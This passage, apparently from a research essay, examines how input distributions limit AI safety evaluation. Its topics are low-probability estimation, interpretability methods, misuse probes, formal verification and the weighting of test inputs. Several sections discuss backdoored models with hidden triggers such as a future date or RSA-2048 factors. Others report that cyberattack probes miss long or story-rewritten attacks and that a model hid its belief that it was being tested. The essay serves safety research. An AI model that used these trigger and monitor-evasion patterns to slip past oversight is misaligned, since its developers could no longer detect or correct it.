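Matolcsi also objects that the attacker's task may be harder than ordinary red teaming. A red-teamer needs only one prompt that works, whereas an attacker who optimises D has to describe a whole distribution of realistic inputs that might contain a failure, without having seen the model fail. ARC had already pointed out that an attack procedure, such as a model trained to attack other models, defines a distribution, so nobody has to write one down. But such a distribution is useful only if the procedure has some chance of producing the trigger, and the estimator then has to analyse the attacking model as well.

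Some triggers are easy to include in a prompt. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An attacker can write prompts with that date, although the model might recognise them as fakes.

A model could instead do harm only once it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplication, but nobody has published a way to find them in a feasible time. If computers become powerful enough, the factors may appear in the news and trigger the harm. The probability that a random 1,024-bit string is one of the two factors is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Even a perfect estimate of such a small failure rate would have practically no effect on training. A generator doesn't help either, because to produce the factors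 reliably it would have to factor the number or already contain the answer.

ARC recognises the problem. In a reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher listed small estimates getting "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections. ARC says D must be flexible enough to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, giving RSA-2048 as its example. One can define such a distribution by a property, such as "prompts that contain two primes whose product is this number", without knowing the primes. An estimator would have to work out how the model responds to prompts with that property from the model's structure. The method for random networks cannot do this, because it starts from the input's known cumulants.

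## Interpretability findings and the data behind them

ARC hopes to calculate a model's failure rate from its parameters. Most interpretability researchers instead start by running a model on a collection of texts and recording its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. These texts are an input distribution, and different texts can lead to different findings about the same model. Readers can easily miss this because the findings concern internal mechanisms, which makes them look like facts about the model alone. Researchers choose an input distribution when they label what a part of the model responds to, train a dictionary of its internal features, disable a component, or train a detector on its activations.

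### One neuron, three meanings

A neuron is a single position in a model's activations, and its value varies with the input. To label a neuron, researchers commonly run many sentences through the model, pick the ten or so that produce the highest values, and look for what they have in common.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared what the same neuron responded to in different datasets, using an early language model from Google. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. In online novels, the top sentences described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had only the Quora questions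 would have labelled the neuron "song meanings" with some confidence.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. The team drew neurons at random, and two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the top-activating sets and 14 percent of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four text collections. Random mixtures of neurons also produced patterns about as often as single neurons did, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has one particular function.

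Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two facts about BERT. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so the top ten in any collection tend to share a subject. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space of possible activations, so the shared subject differs between them.

Some meanings carried over between the datasets. In the novels, about 27 percent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, meaning the word became more common or rarer as the neuron's value rose. About 7 percent of pairs showed a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, and four fifths of those trends ran in the same direction, compared with the half expected if they were unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend checking a label on several datasets rather than giving up on labels.

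*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives reasons to expect the illusion to be less of a problem for neurons that promote one specific next word. What these neurons do depends less on the subject of the text, and the study's top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The study acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. It also doesn't cover how neurons behave below their highest values. This gap affects the whole method, because ten sentences out of 164,246 are 0.006 percent of the inputs.

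### Which features a dictionary learns

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, many researchers now use a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a dictionary of thousands of internal features and approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Training adjusts the features to minimize the average error over a body of text, so a feature's frequency in that text affects whether the dictionary includes it. If two features are equally strong, omitting one that appears once per thousand tokens adds 10,000 times as much to the average error as omitting one that appears once per ten million.

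In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tests dictionaries on artificial activations with 16,384 known features, some much more frequent than others, and assumes that a dictionary with 4,096 entries learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. If a language model had a feature for the string "qzvkfwxjtb" but the dictionary's training text never contained that string, nothing in training would lead the dictionary to include the feature. An explanation written in terms of the dictionary would then leave it out.

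A feature can also be narrower than its label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do 113 yes-or-no tasks from a model's activations. For eight tasks, they made or borrowed test sets that differed from the training data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On these test sets, probes that used dictionary features often did worse than probes that used the raw activations.

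One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The team then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The label was accurate for the English text but left out the feature's dependence on language.

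Labels can also be wrong on familiar text. An AI model labelled another feature "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature picked out Italian places and other Italian items with a score of 0.989.

A dictionary's features may also point in the wrong directions for new text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, which change with the text. They define the *faithfulness gap*, Δ, as the distance between the dictionary's main directions and those the model uses on the new text. Projecting activations onto the dictionary's directions causes some error, and they prove that the avoidable part of this error grows in proportion to Δ², within limits set by how unevenly the activations are spread.

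A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose all activations on the original text lie along a horizontal line, and the dictionary contains only that direction. If activations on the new text lie along a line tilted by 10 degrees, the dictionary loses sin²(10°), or about 3 percent, of their squared length. At 30 degrees, it loses 25 percent.

The team tested dictionaries for two small language models on newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to provoke invented answers. They repaired each dictionary by rotating its directions towards those the model used on the new text, then refitting them. On the prompts, replacing some of GPT-2's activations with the original dictionary's approximation changed the model's prediction error by 0.047, compared with 0.0014 for the repaired dictionary. In one example, where GPT-2 was about to predict "American", the three most important features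 in the original dictionary together pointed away from words for nationalities before the repair and towards them afterwards.

The benefit was much smaller on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where a score for how much the 32 most important features affect the output rose from 0.789 to 0.794. Closing the faithfulness gap is also not enough on its own. When the team rotated GPT-2's dictionary without refitting it, the gap fell to zero but the same kind of score dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. The repair also needs about 2,000 sets of activations from the new text, so it helps a developer who knows that a model will read financial filings, but not one worried about inputs that nobody has collected.

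Even the tests researchers use to compare dictionaries depend on the choice of data. Chanin found that two standard scores, each using only two datasets, could get worse as a dictionary was trained for longer. The most reliable score used 113 datasets, up from five in an older version, though its probes were also fitted more carefully.

An average also depends on how its inputs are weighted. The Jacobian lens, Anthropic's tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, averages measurements from many positions in a text, with equal weight on each. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add mostly noise. Their new version groups similar activations and learns a weight for each group, mainly to discard groups that give poor results. It more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

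### What to put in place of a component

Researchers often test whether a component matters by *ablating* it, which means replacing its activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They can replace the activations with zeros, with the component's average over a dataset, or with its activations on another input from the dataset, which is called resampling. The choice of replacement can determine the result, as three made-up components show.

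| The component's output | What later layers do with it | Zero | Average | Another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | Subtract 5 | Disrupts the model | No effect | No effect |
| +1 or −1, equally often | Square it | Disrupts the model | Disrupts the model | No effect |
| +1 or −1, equally often | Answer yes if it is positive | Wrong half the time | Wrong half the time | Wrong half the time |

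The components in the top two rows give later layers no information about the particular input, but a researcher who used zeros would conclude that both were important. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for resampling on the grounds that researchers usually want to know whether a component carries information relevant to a task, not whether the model would still work without it. Zeros and averages can also give later layers values that they never receive in normal use.

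Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test an entire explanation. One of Redwood's examples is a model that receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is above 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component combines the two results, and component C is irrelevant.

1. Draw an input from the dataset, such as (5, 6, 7).
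2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4). Do the same for B, using an input whose second number is above 3.
3. Replace C's activation with its activation on any input from the dataset.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the model's average performance with its normal performance.

If the explanation is right, these replacements should not change performance. The test is demanding because it checks everything the explanation treats as irrelevant.

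However, every replacement comes from the dataset. Suppose a model also has a component T that detects the string "qzvkfwxjtb" and switches on harmful behaviour, and a researcher's explanation leaves T out. If the string never appears in the dataset, T has the same activation on every input, so resampling it changes nothing and the incomplete explanation passes perfectly. If one input in 1,000 contains the string, resampling T changes the model's behaviour in about 0.2 percent of runs, because the harmful behaviour disappears on inputs with the string and appears on inputs without it. Most researchers would be very satisfied with an explanation that covers the other 99.8 percent. If half the inputs contain the string, the behaviour changes in half the runs and the omission is obvious.

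Redwood Research defines an explanation as an account of how a model implements a behaviour on a stated dataset. Researchers may rewrite the model as a different computation before testing, provided both give the same output on every item in the dataset. Redwood compares the results to arguments that later arguments can overturn, rather than to proofs.

### Probes trained on short prompts

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. A probe needs little compute because it uses activations the model has already computed, whereas a second language model would have to process the whole prompt again. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed before,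 after or inside large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines its scores for tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
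| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Simple arithmetic explains much of why tests on short prompts can miss a probe's failures on long ones. Suppose a probe gives a score of +10 to each token of an attack and −1 to every other token, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. A 100-token attack in a 200-token prompt averages 4.5, but in 900,000 tokens the average is almost exactly −1. A probe that uses the highest score avoids this dilution but raises more false alarms as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, the probe flags a harmless 200-token prompt about once in 5,000 times and a harmless 900,000-token prompt 59 percent of the time.

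Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much. The design with ten-token windows, which also gives some tokens more weight than others, worked nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. A design change can therefore make up for missing data if the designers know what is missing. In this case, the team knew that real users send long prompts and had a test set of them.

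Other changes in the input remained difficult for the probe with ten-token windows, which missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several messages and 42 percent of those that another AI model had rewritten as stories. No probe was best on every test set, and Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed. A probe also worked well as a first filter. Sending a language model the 8 percent of prompts with the least certain probe scores produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

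Each probe's overall score also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. Because attacks are rare, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing the threshold at which a probe raises an alarm. It used the same approach to sum up performance across the test sets. The weighted-average probe that missed 88 percent of long attacks had an overall error of only 3.5 percent, slightly better than the 3.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that missed 55 percent of them.

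### Can a mechanism reveal a failure that no test reached?

There is good reason to expect more from interpretability than from another set of tests, because a model's parameters are the same for every input. A correct account of how they work therefore implies how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

For example, Redwood Research studied a small model that decides whether the brackets in a string are balanced, as in "(())". According to Redwood's explanation, some components check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and another checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Suppose a different model checked only that the numbers were equal. Someone who discovered this would know that it wrongly accepts ")(" and an unlimited number of other strings, even if every unbalanced string in the tests had unequal numbers.

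The prediction's reliability depends on how complete the account is. A correct description of everything the ten-letter model does on ordinary strings could still omit the component that recognises "qzvkfwxjtb". Researchers can inspect that component's parameters even if the model never receives the string, which is the main advantage over testing outputs. But in a large model, they would have to find the component among billions of parameters without seeing it active, using interpretability tools trained on text that lacks the string. Partly because of this difficulty, ARC hopes to find explanations that an algorithm can use. If the trigger depends on a cryptographic secret, researchers might find the check in the parameters and still be unable to produce an input that passes it.

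Some evidence suggests that looking inside a model can expose a fault that the available test data conceal. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a feature that distinguished AI-written from human-written text with a score of 0.82, and found that it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. An ordinary test from the same dataset would have rewarded this shortcut, but someone who knows the mechanism can predict that the feature will fail on human text that ends with a full stop. However, the team could have found the same fault by running a plain probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing what it responded to. In the "living room" case, the French test revealed the failure before researchers looked at the feature to explain it.

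The evidence from large models is more recent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so it matters that the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

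They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without the data that had made the model misaligned. An investigator may therefore not need that data to discover a model's bad behaviour. This is the most encouraging result for the argument, but it does not show that the tool can find a dormant trigger in the parameters. The tool describes activations, so someone still has to run the model on an input that produces some internal sign of the problem.

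The strongest form of the argument would need a complete explanation of models, but the two best-known company teams have moved away from attempting one. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tasks on which researchers can measure success with today's models. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where a simple way of adjusting activations worked better than more complex methods.

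Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Such translation is also becoming more urgent, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on these translation tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

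Unlike a study of stored text, a monitor in production reads activations from the inputs that users actually send, including any that contain a trigger. It can therefore catch a failure as it happens, even if no one predicted the input. But its developers built and tested it on earlier data, so an unfamiliar kind of input can make the monitor fail along with the model. Google DeepMind's first probes, for example, failed on million-token prompts.

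## Formal verification over a set of inputs

Formal verification does not need a sample of text or traffic. A verifier is a program that takes a neural network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the network's output has the property for every input in the set. In the notation of *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the claim is

for all x in X: Φ(x) is not in S,

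where Φ is the network, X is the input set and S contains the unacceptable outputs. This is a worst-case claim, which uses no probabilities, so the choice of X takes the place of the choice of distribution.

A verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time. A *sound* verifier never proves a false claim, and a *complete* one always reaches an answer if it has enough time. The problem is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with network size. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete.

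### A network with two inputs

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = a − b.

Many networks apply the function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, at every neuron. Suppose that an output above 1.5 is dangerous. *Interval bounds* track only the lowest and highest values each quantity could have.

1. x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, so a is between 0 and 2.
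2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 is between −1 and 1, so b is between 0 and 1.
3. The output is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These three steps prove that the output is at most 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the danger limit were 2.5, this would prove the network safe. If the limit were 1.5, the proof would be inconclusive, even though the network's highest output is 1 and it is therefore safe. The bound is loose because step 3 combines the highest a with the lowest b, and no input produces both. When a is 2, both inputs are 1, so b is 1. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

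Dividing the input set makes the bounds tighter. If the verifier cuts the square of possible inputs into four equal squares and repeats the calculation on each, three of them get an upper bound of 1.5 or less. The fourth, where both inputs are at least 0.5, still gets 2, but cutting it into four again lowers the bound to 1.5 on every piece. The resulting seven squares cover the whole set, so their bounds together prove an upper bound of 1.5 for all of it.

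The verifier can also split on a ReLU. If b is zero, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, and so is the output. If b is positive, the output is exactly 1. Two cases are enough here, but a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The best current tools combine tighter bounds with selective splitting, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

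### Ranges of distance, angle and speed

Engineers can sometimes describe the input set in physical units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, were a possible replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and chooses between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad advice in any other encounter.

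One property was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The input set was

- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- a direction within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π is exactly opposite
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one's own aircraft and 960 for the other.

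Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied. The property covers only about one part in 40 million of the networks' full input range by volume, so uniformly random test inputs would rarely fall within it. This set of inputs matters because engineers know what the input values mean, not because such inputs are common.

The guarantee is narrow. At those speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart meet in less than a second, so the proof covers only the last moment of a fast head-on approach. Relative headings run from −π to π, so headings just to either side of exactly opposite fall at opposite ends of the range. The set includes a heading one degree to one side (3.12) but not one degree to the other (−3.12), although the two situations are nearly mirror images.

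Larger sets were harder to verify. The verifier timed out on the claim that, when vertical separation is large, one network never advises a strong turn at any distance, angle or speed. On another large set it found a counterexample, which confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table already seen in simulations.

A verifier can also expose a badly chosen property. When the other aircraft was distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" was never supposed to be the worst-scoring advice, but 35 of 36 networks violated this rule. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Proofs about advice also don't show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested showing this by combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's movements.

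### Small regions around test pictures

Nobody can write down the ranges of pixel values that make a picture a stop sign. Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore usually start from a test picture and let every pixel change by up to a small amount ε. The classifier is *locally robust* at that picture if no such change alters its label. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness:

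certified accuracy = (test pictures with a proof that every allowed change keeps the correct label) / (all test pictures).

The proof covers every input within each region, but the published percentage is an average over a test distribution that weights each picture equally.

Ladner and colleagues report results for two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with ε set to 2/255 of the full brightness range. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures.

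| Classifier | Correct on unchanged pictures | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider version | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

If the classifiers are robust on all the unresolved pictures, the true shares are 72.6 percent for the standard version and 74.6 percent for the wider one. The figures therefore don't show which classifier is more robust. Certified accuracy may understate robustness, but unlike a score based on a search for attacks, it doesn't overstate it.

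The 66.04 percent figure applies to new pictures only if they come from the same distribution as the test pictures, and even then it has a sampling error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. By the transfer bounds, if some kinds of picture are up to twice as common in use as in the test, the share without a guarantee could rise from 34 to 68 percent.

The regions cover almost none of the input space. A handwritten digit stored as 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, so the possible pictures fill a 784-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. A region with a radius of 0.1 is at most 0.2 wide in each dimension, so it fills at most

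0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

of the cube. A million such regions fill at most 10⁻⁵⁴².

This fraction is the chance that a uniform draw from the cube lands in the region. It is a poor guide to coverage in use, because most of the cube is visual noise that no camera would produce. But ordinary new pictures usually fall outside the regions too. Moving a white digit one pixel sideways on a black background changes some pixels by nearly 1, about ten times the allowed amount. Proofs about the test pictures of a 7 therefore usually do not cover a new handwritten 7. Any prediction about that new picture relies on the average, as it would with an ordinary test.

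A set of inputs can be defined in physical terms and still be tiny. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the set contains the views from a camera that moves by up to 10 micrometres or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write the code, finished close behind.

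The share of problems solved is not a success rate for networks in general, because the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones, and because the networks and input sets vary widely.

| Task | Parameters | Numbers per input | Input set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within stated bounds |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | A box around paraphrases of one sentence |
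| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Classifying pictures with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one picture |
| Classifying pictures with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one picture |

Only the control tasks have an input set that covers everything the network could receive within its operating bounds, and each of their inputs has at most six numbers. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, present an obstacle beyond their number of parameters because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The proposers made their transformers shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

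The reliability of even a finished proof depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample at least once. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times, and the winning tool did so once. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check.

### From proofs to prompt families

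The competition's sentence task shows one difficulty in extending this work to language. An existing language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the speaker is a robot. The proposers paraphrased each such question, found the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and asked verifiers to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and much of the box may not correspond to any sentence.

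When verification works directly on text, the set of inputs is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model would need a number of queries proportional to the size of the set. It concludes that verification needs a set with a structure the verifier can use, such as all strings that fit a formal pattern.

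Formal verification of language model internals has so far covered small parts of old models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2. Attention is the operation that determines how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. The bounds hold in small neighbourhoods of five sample inputs. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGGNet-16, and bounds on two of its layers do not guarantee anything about the text it writes.

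Another group of researchers offers statistical certificates instead. In *QuaCer-C* (2024), Chaudhary, Jain and Singh introduced them for reading comprehension. The published version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), builds questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places or diseases, and adds synonyms and distracting text. The procedure is the same for other properties:

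1. Write a program that generates random prompts of a certain kind.
2. Draw N prompts independently and run the model on each.
3. Count the acceptable replies, k.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable reply.

If 450 of 500 replies are acceptable, the 95 percent interval runs from about 87 to 92.5 percent. With no failures, the one-sided calculation gives the rule of three.

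These certificates again depend on a distribution, which the program in step 1 defines. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such programs. One example tests a model on conversations that lead towards a harmful request. Each question is a point in a graph, links join questions with similar meanings, and a random path through the graph becomes a conversation. A different rule for choosing paths would give a different certificate for the same model and questions. The certificate doesn't cover conversations that the graph cannot produce.

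Chaudhary and colleagues argue that this is the strongest guarantee attainable for real deployments, because a language model will always fail on some prompts and a universal claim would be false. They found that Qwen-VL gave unsafe or incorrect driving advice at least 90 percent of the time in simulated right turns in the rain, and that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts, with 95 percent confidence.

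*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that explores the tree of possible replies to one prompt and adds up their probabilities. If it has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 90 percent and unacceptable ones with 2 percent, the chance of an acceptable reply must be between 90 and 98 percent. This gives firm limits on q(x) for that prompt, whereas sampling gives only an estimate. Extending the result to a family of prompts still requires a distribution over them.

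### A model of the world as the input set

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call for proofs about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. They argue that testing is not enough, partly because deployment can change the inputs. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million safe miles, but other drivers might then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

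The proposal uses a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and the effects of its outputs. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Some versions give an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm never happens.

The world model determines which situations the guarantee covers, much as the input set X does for a single network. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the verifier to cover every one. This avoids having to estimate how many drivers are aggressive, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to include. If the set includes a driver swerving into the car at the last moment, no one can prove that the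 car never crashes, but if the set leaves this out, the proof doesn't apply when a driver does it.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, supports formal methods as part of a portfolio but argues that many papers claim too much. Even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for current verifiers. The proposal partly avoids this problem because the verifier may check the AI's output, such as a plan or software, without analysing the AI itself.

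Another objection in the talk is that computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be wrong about the running program. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their verifier used rounded arithmetic and did not guarantee soundness. The organisers of the 2026 competition fixed the software that checks counterexamples, but some counterexamples very close to a limit may still pass or fail depending on numerical details. Verifiers can allow for rounding by leaving a margin, which makes their bounds looser.

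A more basic objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit and can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 1,000, that bound is 90 percent after 105 steps but only 37 percent after 1,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof.

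Critics also doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough model for the gravest risks. The talk's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences that come with a proof of safety for humans. Biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they could not write the world model such a proof needs. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than their point about assumptions, because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan and can correct mistakes along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm.

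Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple led. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a decision in late 2025 to move effort away from one planned technical area and expand another, with cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. ARIA (2025) said one reason was that feedback is faster in information technology, which matters because it expects AI to change society sooner than it had assumed. It also cited an American military research programme that, a decade ago, showed formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. For such software, the input set can be every message that could arrive over a network, so the proof does not require a model of human behaviour.

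## Weighting inputs by use, by danger or equally

Evaluators have to decide how much each input counts because nobody has a safety proof that covers every message a chatbot could receive. They can weight inputs by how often people send them, concentrate on the most dangerous ones, or count all of them equally. There is a good argument for each option, and the choice can change how two models rank against each other.

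### The case for weighting by use

Harm happens only on inputs that someone sends. A developer deciding whether to release a model should want to know the expected number of failures, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the failure rate under the deployment distribution. Broadwater uses this formula to argue that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected incidents. A single known failure doesn't give that number. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that, for ordinary software, a counterexample shows that failure is possible but not whether the failure rate meets a required limit.

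How often a fault appears in use also matters when choosing what to repair. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares debug testing, which is meant to find faults to remove, with operational testing, which samples inputs by use to assess reliability. The comparison is based on how reliable the software is after repairs. Debug testing can find many more faults and still leave the software less reliable, unless it tends to find the important ones. If one team fixes 50 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million inputs, and another fixes a single fault that causes a failure once in 10,000, the second team prevents 200 times as many failures.

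Evaluators who sample from real use also don't have to foresee every way a model could fail. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends mostly on replaying enough conversations and auditing them well.

The argument for weighting inputs by use is most convincing when no single failure does much damage. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that good average performance on the decisions that actually arise is then enough. If the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it and the total harm stays small. This defence applies to a product that its developer keeps updating, but not to a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot retrain the copies.

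### The case for weighting by danger

Attackers deliberately send inputs that make a model fail, so the rarity of those inputs among ordinary users is no protection. A similar problem arises if a model behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. The trigger would appear in nearly all of that year's traffic, even though it appears in none of today's.

Some harms are also too serious to average with good outcomes. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) reserves the word "catastrophe" for harms that must never occur, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He describes a system's performance with two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the system earns if none occurs, so a high reward cannot make up for a catastrophe.

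Random samples of ordinary traffic are an impractical way to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. A service with 100 million prompts a day handles 36.5 billion a year. To keep the chance of a catastrophe in a year below 1 percent, the failure rate has to be below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ per prompt. By the rule of three, showing this with random samples would take about 11 trillion tests without a failure, or 300 years of traffic. Weighting inputs by use may still define the right quantity to estimate, but evaluators need to concentrate their tests on inputs where failures are likely.

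Even Christiano's standard excludes some conceivable inputs. A record of events counts as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the system to handle them. Someone has to decide which inputs are plausible, and the rest get no weight.

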